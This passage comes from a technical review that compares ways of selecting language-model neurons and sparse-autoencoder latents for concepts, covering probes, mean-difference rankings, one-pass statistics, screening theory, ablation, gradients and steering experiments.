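Two other studies compared rankings without an initial filter, although they ranked coordinates of word representations, not feed-forward neurons. Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with two classifiers to find out whether a probe's accuracy reflects the ranking or the classifier.

One of the three rankings is Probeless, which extends the mean difference to several labels. The linear ranking sorts coordinates by their average absolute weight in a trained linear probe. The Gaussian ranking fits a multidimensional bell curve to each class, then repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves the resulting classifier. Ranking all 768 coordinates this way means testing about 295,000 sets. This is feasible because the curve fitted to all the coordinates also contains the curve for any subset, so the classifier needs no retraining.

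Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking and added a random one. They tested all 14 combinations of ranking and classifier in 156 settings, each consisting of a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense, and a layer of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the settings, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as hoped. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier with its own ranking. In other settings, the Gaussian classifier failed because few activations followed bell curves, and the linear classifier was more accurate even with a reversed ranking.

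Some of the Gaussian classifier's success came from memorising words. To measure this, the researchers gave each word a random label and tested how well the classifiers could predict those labels. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels, so a less accurate classifier can be more selective. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every setting.

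To compare the rankings fairly, we have to keep the classifier the same. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but not for large sets, where its own ranking did better. Ranking by mean difference gave decent accuracy, but usually less than either of the other rankings.

This supports the suspicion that the Pythia table understates how much joint selection can help, but the difference may have another cause. The Gaussian method also scores each coordinate separately when it picks its first one. It scores them by classification performance, which accounts for the scatter within classes, whereas the mean difference doesn't. Some of the Gaussian method's advantage for small sets could therefore come from a better univariate score.

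### Agreement is not accuracy

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* compared six methods on BERT and two related models. The methods included the mean difference, the Gaussian method, and three rankings by the weights of a linear probe. One probe uses an L1 penalty, one uses a penalty on squared weights (ridge), and one uses both (elastic net).

The sixth method is a univariate filter called intersection over union. For each neuron, it counts the words that have the concept and on which the neuron is highly active, then divides by the number of words that meet at least one of these conditions. If a neuron is highly active on 50 words and 40 of them are among the 100 nouns in the data, its score for nouns is 40/110, or 0.36.

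The table shows results for parts of speech in BERT. The accuracies, reported for four of the methods, come from a linear classifier without a penalty and are averages over all layers, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 | Average overlap | Overlap with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
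| Intersection over union | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| L1 probe | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Ridge probe | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Elastic-net probe | | | | | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian | | | | | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 100 neurons, the ridge ranking has an error rate of 2%, compared with 4% for the mean difference. The L1 ranking is at most one percentage point better than the mean difference, and no better with 70 or more neurons, possibly because an L1 penalty sets many weights to zero and so leaves the lower part of the ranking in arbitrary order.

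The researchers consider accuracy a poor standard here because measuring it with a linear classifier favours rankings that come from linear classifiers. This bias matters if we use accuracy to decide which neurons represent a concept. If we only want an accurate linear probe with few neurons, accuracy is the right measure and ridge is the better choice.

An alternative standard is how far the methods agree. The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons they share divided by the number of distinct neurons across the two lists, so two lists of ten with six in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The consensus score also uses the order of the neurons in each list. In lists of three, for example, a neuron gets three votes for first place, two for second and one for third. The neurons with the most votes form a consensus list, and each method's score is its overlap with that list.

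The mean difference had the highest consensus score in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer, which the researchers take as a sign of reliability. But ridge, the most accurate method, scored much lower. The Gaussian method scored lowest, although Antverg and Belinkov found that its ranking worked best for small sets.

The votes are not independent either. The L1 and elastic-net probes share up to 64% of their top neurons, and the mean difference shares up to 66% with elastic net and 55% with L1. We should expect these methods to agree, because the neuron with the largest mean difference is also the first to enter an L1 probe, as shown earlier, though the researchers describe them as different kinds of method that reach similar results. The researchers acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods can skew the vote, and that a method which found entirely different neurons would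 score badly. We can't tell from agreement whether such a method is wrong or has found something the others missed.

The study does give one reason to prefer the mean difference for listing neurons. Between the middle and last layers of BERT, elastic net's consensus score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while the mean difference's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The researchers attribute such drops to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a group of similar ones, and small differences in the data can decide which, whereas a univariate filter gives the whole group similar scores.

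### Brute-force search on autoencoder latents

With few enough candidates, we can test every subset and see how close the one chosen by ranking comes to the best. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse-autoencoder latents in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They ranked latents by their individual F1 scores and labeled an input positive only if all the selected latents were active.

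Adding a latent to such a rule removes false positives but also some true positives. Suppose 10% of inputs have the concept, and each latent is active on 90% of those inputs and 20% of the rest, independently of the other latents within each class.

| Latents that must all be active | Positives found | Negatives wrongly included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 81% | 4% | 0.75 |
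| 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.2% | 0.79 |

The best rule uses three latents. Combining latents can also help in real autoencoders. In one that Zhang and colleagues trained on image embeddings, combining five latents raised the F1 for pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, from 0.446 to 0.768.

The brute-force tests used synthetic data in which each input is a point on a plane and each concept is a cluster of points. Each autoencoder had at most 16 latents for each of the two dimensions, or 32 in total. Ranking by individual F1 reached almost the same maximum as the brute-force search but needed more latents, similar to the result for Pythia neurons.

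Exhaustive search was impractical on embeddings of images and review sentences, so Zhang and colleagues compared ranking by F1 with sparse logistic regression and with forward selection, which adds one latent at a time. In standard ReLU autoencoders, the ranking needed far fewer latents than the other methods to reach a similar F1. In autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active latents per input, logistic regression needed the fewest latents, but the ranking generally reached the highest F1. They conclude that the ranking is close to optimal.

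That conclusion depends on the rule for combining latents. A rule that requires every latent to be active can't use a latent whose activity counts against the concept, so it prevents the noise cancellation described in the previous section. Logistic regression may select latents for their negative weights, which would put it at a disadvantage under such a rule.

The best selections also scored well below a linear probe on the original embeddings. For the images, the probe had an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 and 0.752 for the best latent combinations in the two kinds of autoencoder. The probe's score comes from its own training data, so the comparison is only rough.

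### Scoring half a million neurons in one pass

We can calculate mean differences without storing any activations. The same procedure also gives the standardised difference, correlation and F-statistic:

1. For each neuron, start four totals at zero: the sum of its activations and the sum of their squares, separately for positives and negatives. Also count the examples in each class.
2. Run the model on a batch of labelled text and read the activations.
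3. Add each activation and its square to the totals for its class, then discard the activation.
4. After the last batch, divide the sums by the counts to get the class averages. For each class, the variance is the average square minus the square of the average.

In the report's first example, neuron 1 output 3 and 5 on the French texts and 1 on both of the others. Its French activations sum to 8 and their squares sum to 34, so the mean is 4 and the variance is 34/2 − 4² = 1. For the other texts, both sums are 2, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0. The mean difference is 3 and the pooled variance is 0.5, so $d$ is 3/√0.5 ≈ 4.2.

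The last subtraction can go wrong if a neuron's average is large compared with its scatter. With an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average square is 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.06 apart, so the variance of 0.01 disappears. We can use 64-bit totals or Welford's method, which updates the average and the sum of squared deviations directly. When activation $x$ arrives as the $n$th example of its class, the updates are

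$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{x - m_{\text{old}}}{n}, \qquad M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} + (x - m_{\text{old}})(x - m_{\text{new}})$$

and the variance at the end is $M/n$. For the French texts, $m$ starts at 3 and $M$ at 0. The activation of 5 changes them to 4 and 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the variance is again 1.

The memory this takes doesn't depend on the amount of text. The table shows the memory needed for the 524,288 neurons of Pythia 6.9B, using eight bytes for each running total, two for each stored activation and four for each remaining value.

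| What we keep | Memory |
|---|---|
| Sums for the mean difference | 8 MB |
| Sums and sums of squares | 17 MB |
| Histograms with 100 bins for each class | 420 MB |
| Covariances between neurons in the same layer | 34 GB |
| Covariances between all neurons | 1.1 TB |
| Every activation on a million tokens | 1.05 TB |

Exact AUROCs and nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information require the individual activations. Histograms can approximate both in one pass, but we have to choose the bin edges in advance. With the covariances within a layer, we can find the best linear discriminant or run the correlation version of mRMR, the redundancy-penalising method described earlier. Training a logistic probe usually takes many passes over the activations.

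The running totals also add little computation. Squaring and adding takes about three operations per neuron, or 1.6 million per token, which is about 0.01% of the roughly 14 billion needed to run the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Updating the covariances within every layer would take about as much arithmetic as running the model.

One pass over the dataset can score neurons for many concepts. If the negatives for each concept are all the remaining examples, we keep one set of totals for the whole dataset and one for each concept's positives, then subtract to get the totals for the negatives. For 100 concepts, this takes up about 850 MB. Using L1 probes for 100 concepts requires fitting at least 100 probes for each layer.

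The mean difference also has no settings to tune. An L1 probe needs a penalty strength, the nearest-neighbour method needs a number of neighbours, and the optimal search needs both a penalty and a time limit. Gurnee and colleagues chose these settings on a small subset of models and concepts because tuning them for every trial would have taken too much computation. Better tuning might have improved the slower methods' results, but it would have multiplied the computation they required.

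These savings matter most for large models and many concepts. If a researcher has already stored averages for a few thousand texts and wants neurons for one concept in one layer, a better method takes only seconds.

We still need the selected neurons' activations to train a probe on them, and a second pass can collect these. Storing the activations of 1,024 neurons in one layer for the 28,084 parliamentary sequences takes about 58 MB at two bytes per activation.

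### The current default

Mean difference has become a standard way to select autoencoder latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders and applied it to over 200 of them. One test measures how well a few latents predict a known concept. It averages each latent over the tokens of a text, keeps the one, two or five latents with the largest mean differences, and trains a logistic probe on them. The test covers 35 concepts, with 4,000 training examples each.

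Karvonen and colleagues chose the mean difference because Gurnee and colleagues had found it fast, simple and comparable to more complex methods. Speed mattered because they wanted each evaluation to take no more than one or two hours per autoencoder. However, the comparison they relied on involved at most 1,024 preselected neurons, while many of their autoencoders have about 65,000 latents. For some other tests, they select latents by other criteria, such as how much each one contributes to a trained probe.

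In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank up to a million sparse autoencoder latents by absolute mean difference, keep the top 16 or 128, and train an L1-penalised logistic probe on them. Across 113 datasets, these probes were on average less accurate than logistic regression on the model's ordinary activations. The researchers also added the probes to a set of five standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. They chose the latent probes for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

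Kantamneni and colleagues see this as evidence about the usefulness of autoencoders, but the way the latents were selected could also have contributed to the result. The ordinary probe could use every coordinate of the residual stream, while the autoencoder probe could use at most 128 latents, all with large mean differences. Autoencoder probes improved as the number of latents increased, so the limit probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

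Selection by mean difference can also make a benchmark's results less stable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With one latent, accuracy on the original probing test varied enough that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. With five latents, they would have to differ by at least 0.012. One likely reason is that different samples can change which latent ranks first, which matters less when the probe uses several.

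A newer version based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable test that Chanin examined, with thresholds of 0.004 for one latent and 0.008 for five. These thresholds suggest how much data we need to compare selection methods. In the Pythia table, the mean difference is never more than 0.016 behind the best method in F1. We could easily miss a gap of that size in a single run on a few datasets, although Chanin's thresholds are for accuracy rather than F1.

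### When is it safe to filter first?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast filter to find promising neurons and layers, then a slower method to improve and verify the selection. The slower method can remove redundant neurons, but it can't recover any that the filter discarded.

Fan and Lv gave conditions under which this loss is unlikely in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultrahigh Dimensional Feature Space* (2008). They assume that the label is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise:

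$$y = \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \varepsilon$$

Only a few of the weights $\beta_j$ are nonzero, and the aim is to keep all the variables that have one. Fan and Lv rank the variables by absolute correlation with $y$ and keep a number smaller than the number of examples $n$. One of their suggestions is $n/\log n$, which is about 145 for 1,000 examples and 480 for 4,000. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

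$$P(\text{the filter keeps every variable with } \beta_j \neq 0) = 1 - O\!\left(e^{-C n^{1-2\kappa}/\log n}\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and $\kappa$ describes how small the nonzero weights can be. The probability of losing a relevant variable therefore approaches zero as $n$ grows. This remains true even if the number of variables grows almost exponentially with a power of $n$, which is why the result is relevant to layers with many more neurons than labelled texts. The constant is unknown in practice, so the theorem doesn't tell us the risk for a particular dataset.

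One condition is that the nonzero weights don't shrink too quickly as $n$ grows, and another limits how strongly the variables vary together. The crucial condition for our purposes is that every relevant variable must be correlated with the label on its own. More precisely, there must be some constant $c > 0$ such that

$$|\text{cov}(y, x_j)| \ge c\,|\beta_j|$$

for every variable with a nonzero weight.

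The formality neuron from the previous section violates this condition because it has a large weight in the best linear probe but zero covariance with the label. Collecting more texts doesn't help, because the neuron's measured correlation approaches zero, as it does for irrelevant neurons. Nobody has shown that language models satisfy the condition, so the theorem can't guarantee that a filter such as the one in the Pythia comparison is safe.

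The theorem also concerns correlations, whereas most of the studies above filter by raw mean difference. A neuron with small activations could satisfy Fan and Lv's condition but miss the top 1,024 because its mean difference is also small. Filtering by correlation avoids this, and the only extra computation is the sums of squares.

Fan and Lv's filter can miss variables that matter only in combination, so they proposed an iterative version. It filters once, fits a model to the selected variables, and then ranks the remaining variables by their correlation with the model's errors. For the formality neuron, that correlation was −0.36, which is about 11 standard errors from zero with 1,000 texts. The most extreme of 16,384 unrelated neurons would be only about four standard errors from zero, so the second round would easily find the formality neuron.

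Each extra round requires another pass with running sums, which still takes little computation compared with searching over subsets. An extra round also lets us check a filter. If the second round finds neurons with strong correlations and they improve the probe on new data, the first round discarded useful neurons. This check would still miss neurons that form an exclusive-or.

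## Whether high-scoring neurons are the ones the model uses

A neuron can predict a concept accurately without affecting the model's output. The scores and probe accuracies described so far measure what an observer can learn from the neurons. To find out whether the model relies on a neuron, we have to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

### Carried and used information

Suppose two neurons both output 1 on French texts and 0 on all others. The later layers add twice the first neuron's activation to the score for "le" as the next word, but the second neuron has no effect on their output. Every filter ranks the two neurons equally, and a probe works equally well with either, even though the model uses only the first. Setting the first neuron to zero on a French text divides the odds of "le" by about seven, while setting the second to zero changes nothing.

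An intervention runs the model up to a chosen layer, changes some activations there, and then runs the remaining layers. One type, ablation, sets the activations to zero or to their average over some reference texts. The other type shifts them towards the values they usually have in another class.

Ablation can mislead in two ways. If a neuron averages 5.0 on one class and 5.1 on the other, setting it to zero changes its value by about fifty times the gap between the classes, which may disrupt behavior unrelated to the concept. And if several neurons can substitute for one another, like those for "an", ablating one may have no effect even though the model uses them all.

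### Changing "sleeps" to "slept"

Antverg and Belinkov used both types of intervention to test the same three rankings of multilingual BERT's 768 coordinates. They studied number, tense and gender in English, Spanish and French, again in three layers. For every word with the attribute, they changed the top $k$ coordinates and recorded which word the model predicted. An ideal intervention on tense changes the prediction from "sleeps" to "slept", which has the same dictionary form but a different tense. Their main measure is the share of all predictions that change in this way.

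In most cases, setting about 400 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not cause more errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. No ranking was clearly better than another.

Shifting worked much better. To change an attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, they used

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

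where $h_j$ is coordinate $j$ and $q_j(z)$ is its average on words with value $z$. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest. Suppose the top coordinate averages 0.5 on singular words and 0.2 on plural ones. Making a singular word plural then lowers it by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, far past the plural average.

The table gives the share of predictions that changed as intended at the point where the share levelled off, with the number of changed coordinates in brackets.

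| Setting | Mean difference | Linear probe | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 0.40 (80) | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 0.37 (50) | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) |
| French number, layer 12 | 0.33 (120) | 0.07 (110) | 0.11 (150) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 0.46 (30) | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) |

The mean difference had the highest share in 19 of the 24 settings, and it needed fewer coordinates than the linear ranking in 20. This reverses the probing results, where it usually came last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons that the model uses. But its interventions also caused more unintended errors. For Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of predictions were wrong, including the 37% that changed as intended.

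The advantage was smaller in XLM-R, another multilingual model. The mean difference had the highest share in 11 settings and the linear ranking in eight, and the two tied in five.

### Does the intervention favour its own ranking?

The shift moves each coordinate in proportion to its mean difference, so ranking by mean difference also selects the coordinates that move the most. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking moves the representation further with the same number of coordinates and the same multipliers.

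Suppose one coordinate has a mean difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and another has a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the classes better, with a $d$ of 2 against 1, so a probe might rely on it more. A shift of 8 times the mean difference moves the first by 4.8 and the second by 0.8. If later layers were equally sensitive to both, shifting the first would have six times the effect of shifting the second.

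Scaling each shift by the mean difference could explain at least part of the advantage over the probe-based rankings. It also explains why shifting the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect, since those edits were tiny. The advantage disappeared under ablation, which doesn't scale its edits by the mean difference, but ablation worked too poorly to be a good test.

The size of the edits can't be the whole explanation, because a large edit in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to change a verb's tense while keeping its dictionary form. For English tense, the linear ranking also did better in all three layers despite its smaller edits. The selected coordinates therefore affect the attribute, but the experiment doesn't show whether they affect it more, per unit of change, than the coordinates the probes selected. To find out, we would have to scale the edits from each ranking to the same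 overall length.

### Why observation can't settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even a better score computed from the same recorded activations can't, in general, predict what an intervention will do. They study sparse-autoencoder latents, but the argument also applies to neurons.

Suppose we record two neurons on two texts. Both neurons output 1 on the first text and 3 on the second, and the model's output is 0 on the first and 2 on the second. At least three different rules fit these observations:

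| Rule for the output | First text | Second text | Effect of raising neuron 2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 − 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| neuron 2 − 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The recorded numbers are the same under all three rules, so every correlation, mean difference and probe weight is the same too. But depending on the rule, raising neuron 2 can leave the output unchanged, increase it or decrease it. The two neurons always move together in the data, so the data don't show what happens when only one moves.

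The general argument has four steps:

1. The differences between the recorded activation vectors span a limited set of directions, at most $n - 1$ for $n$ texts.
2. If there are more neurons than that, some direction is at right angles to all these differences.
3. We can add a term to the model's output that grows along this direction but is zero on every recorded text. The outputs on those texts stay the same, and so does every score.
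4. An intervention that moves the activations partly along this direction now has an extra effect. By choosing the slope of the added term, we can make the total effect any number, positive or negative.

With 1,000 texts and a layer of 16,384 neurons, the differences between the texts' activations span at most 999 dimensions. If these dimensions were random, about 97% of the length of an edit to one neuron would lie outside them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. But they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, so this figure doesn't describe natural text in general.

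The proof also allows the model to respond in any way to activations that were not recorded, whereas a trained model is one particular function. High-scoring neurons could still have large effects in practice, but we need evidence beyond the recorded activations and outputs to know whether they do.

### Predicting an effect from gradients

When we have the model's weights, we can get that evidence without performing every intervention. We choose a number $F$ that describes the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and calculate its derivative with respect to each activation $a_j$. If the intervention changes each activation by $\delta_j$, the predicted change in the output is

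$$\sum_j \delta_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 has a predicted ablation effect of −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.01 has a predicted effect of only −0.05. Guo and colleagues average this prediction over prompts and call the result the intervention attribution.

One backward pass per prompt gives the derivatives for all the neurons and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Ablating the 524,288 neurons of Pythia 6.9B one at a time would take 524,288 forward passes per prompt. We can also keep running totals of activation times derivative, as we do for the mean difference.

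The choice of $F$ determines what the ranking means. If $F$ is the log-probability of the correct next word, neurons that help with any prediction can score highly. To find neurons for French, we need $F$ to be an output specific to French, such as the difference in log-probability between a French continuation and an English one.

The gradient's prediction assumes that the derivative stays the same throughout the change. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally often 0 or 2 and the output is its square divided by four. The gradient predicts that ablation will lower the output by 1 on average, while a linear probe predicts 0.5. Ablation actually lowers the output by 1 when the activation is 2 and doesn't change it when the activation is 0, so the average drop is 0.5, as the probe predicted.

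### Gradients against a linear probe

Gradients nevertheless did far better than the probe in four real models, each paired with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and addition, and $F$ was the log-probability of the correct answer. The probe was a linear regression of $F$ on the projection of the model's last-token activations onto a latent's direction. Guo and colleagues used the slope to predict the effect of ablating the latent, then ablated it at every token except the first. Errors are in standard deviations of $F$ within each task.

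| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe's signs look worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for any latent that was inactive there. Probes that averaged over tokens, as many neuron rankings do, rarely predicted zero, but their signs still disagreed with the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model.

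The probes also overstated how much the output would change. For latents chosen for their large probe slopes, the typical slope was about 130 to 400 times the response to a small shift. One reason is that neurons can rise together. In the table of three rules, a probe on neuron 1 has a slope of 1 even when only neuron 2 affects the output.

In one example from Gemma 2 9B, a larger edit had a smaller effect. After the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked latents by FDFI, an importance measure that accounts for dependence between latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. However, their selection rule required gradients to do better than FDFI, and no other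 case met it, so this example is only an illustration.

The gradient's advantage fades as the change gets larger. In all 28 combinations of model and task, it identified the latent with the largest response to a small shift. It did so in 16 when the shift was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, and in only five when the shift was five times that size. Guessing would succeed in about three. The gradient may therefore also be unreliable for shifts as large as those in the BERT experiments.

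### Choosing sets to ablate

Guo and colleagues then used each method to select sets of up to ten latents, and ablated them on prompts they hadn't used for the gradient, correlation, rank-test, mean-difference or probe scores. The mean difference and the rank test compared prompts in the top third by log-probability with those in the bottom third. The table shows the size of each set's average effect, calculated from the reported differences.

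| Selection method | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.467 | 0.511 | 2.165 | 0.310 |
| FDFI | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.785 | 0.104 |
| Mean difference | 0.136 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.074 |
| Correlation | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Rank test | 0.052 | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Probe slope | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The gradient sets had larger effects than the correlation, rank-test and probe-slope sets in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than the mean-difference sets in 24. Their average advantage over the mean-difference sets was no longer significant after correcting for the five comparisons.

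The comparison favours gradients in one respect. Guo and colleagues chose the gradient set to have the largest total predicted effect, so its latents mostly push the output in the same direction. The other methods select latents without regard to the direction of their effects, so those effects can cancel out.

Neurons ranked highly by mean difference had larger effects than those ranked highly by correlation in three of the four models, and larger effects than those ranked highly by the rank test in all four. This fits the earlier argument that raw scale matters for a neuron's effect.

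### Removing the top neurons

Other studies, including the language-neuron study described earlier, have ablated high-scoring feed-forward neurons directly. Siam and colleagues deleted neurons from mathematics and coding models in order of score. Their score compares the target task with questions about passages and everyday dialogue.

Deleting the top 10% of neurons in every layer reduced accuracy on the target task to almost zero. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, deleting the bottom 10% lowered accuracy only from 94% to 92%, and even deleting the bottom 35% left it at 58%. Random deletion, tested with two seeds, did more damage than deleting the bottom-ranked neurons.

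The target task therefore depends on some of the high-scoring neurons. But 10% is about 1,900 neurons per layer in the larger models, and many of these might process digits or program syntax instead of solving problems. Removing the top neurons affected the other tasks much less, but Siam and colleagues scored those tasks by how similar the answers were to the original model's, which is more forgiving than accuracy.

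### Steering away from medical errors

Changing neurons to improve a model's answers is harder than changing them to break the model. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce false answers to medical questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes detected false answers with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86. They then changed activations in the layer where detection worked best and tested the effect on a held-out fifth of the questions.

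One experiment tested three kinds of shift: to selected neurons, along the main direction of variation in the activations, and along the direction between the class averages. The controls were shifts to random neurons, shifts along unrelated directions, and a shift of zero. Shifting the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the experiment's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit after correction for multiple tests, and stronger shifts didn't increase the share of correct answers.

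Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a benefit. In one dataset, for example, Llama gave only 89 false answers, so the held-out fifth would contain about 18.

The detection scores may also be confounded by differences between datasets. The share of false answers varies from 7% to 75% across datasets for PMC-LLaMA, and the reported example counts suggest that the main AUROCs pool all four datasets. If so, a detector based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.76 for this model, almost as high as the probe's 0.77. Within the two exam datasets, the PMC-LLaMA probes reached only about 0.6. Some high-scoring neurons might therefore respond to the type of question, in which case changing them would be unlikely to correct an answer. This can't fully explain the results for Llama, whose probes also worked well within each dataset.

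### Steering towards correct reasoning

In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for mathematics and coding. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, averaged each neuron's activation over each solution, and calculated the mean difference. They kept only neurons whose average was positive for one class and negative for the other, then selected the 50 with the largest differences across all layers.

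Their method first uses a separate classifier to predict from the problem whether the model will fail. Only if the classifier predicts failure does the method add a multiple of the mean difference to each selected neuron's activation, at every step of writing the solution. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-1.7B solved from two years of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

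| Version | AIME 2024, out of 23 | AIME 2025, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| Ranked by probe weight, without failure prediction | 10 | 11 |
| Ranked by mean difference, without failure prediction | 13 | 10 |
| Ranked by mean difference, without sign filter | 12 | 10 |
| Full method | 14 | 12 |

The improvements of 13 and 14 percentage points each correspond to three extra problems. If steering had no real effect and only three problems changed outcome, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Without steering, removing "Let's think step by step" from the prompt had effects of similar size, lowering the 2024 result from 11 to 7 and raising the 2025 result from 9 to 11.

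The evidence that mean difference selects better neurons than probe weights is even weaker. Without failure prediction, selecting neurons by mean difference solved 23 of the 45 problems, and selecting them by probe weights solved 21.

Results on larger tests are more convincing but show smaller gains. The method improved accuracy on all ten benchmarks, though some of the benchmarks contain the same problems. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.1%. Dong and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on two AIME sets. Accuracy rose by 9 and 14 percentage points when the model always chose the most likely next token, but over four runs with random sampling the average gain was about one point on each set, which is within the variation between runs.

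### What would reconcile the studies

The two steering studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A gain of about one percentage point in mathematics is compatible with a medical effect too small to detect. They also differ in several ways that could matter:

- Dong and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which prevents the type of problem from influencing the ranking. Vankadaru and colleagues compared answers to different questions.
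- The mathematics study changed neurons in many layers throughout long solutions, while the medical study changed one layer and restricted the length of the answers.
- A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another, so a small push might help. If it never learned a medical fact, shifting a few neurons can't supply it.

A direct test would apply both ranking methods to the same model and questions, using correct and incorrect answers to each question. The control neurons should come from the same layers, and all the edits should have the same length. Gradients could show in advance whether to expect the selected neurons to affect the correct answer more than the controls do. The test would also need far more questions than AIME provides. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 48% to 53% takes roughly 1,600 independent attempts each with and without steering, though testing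 both versions on the same questions would reduce that number.
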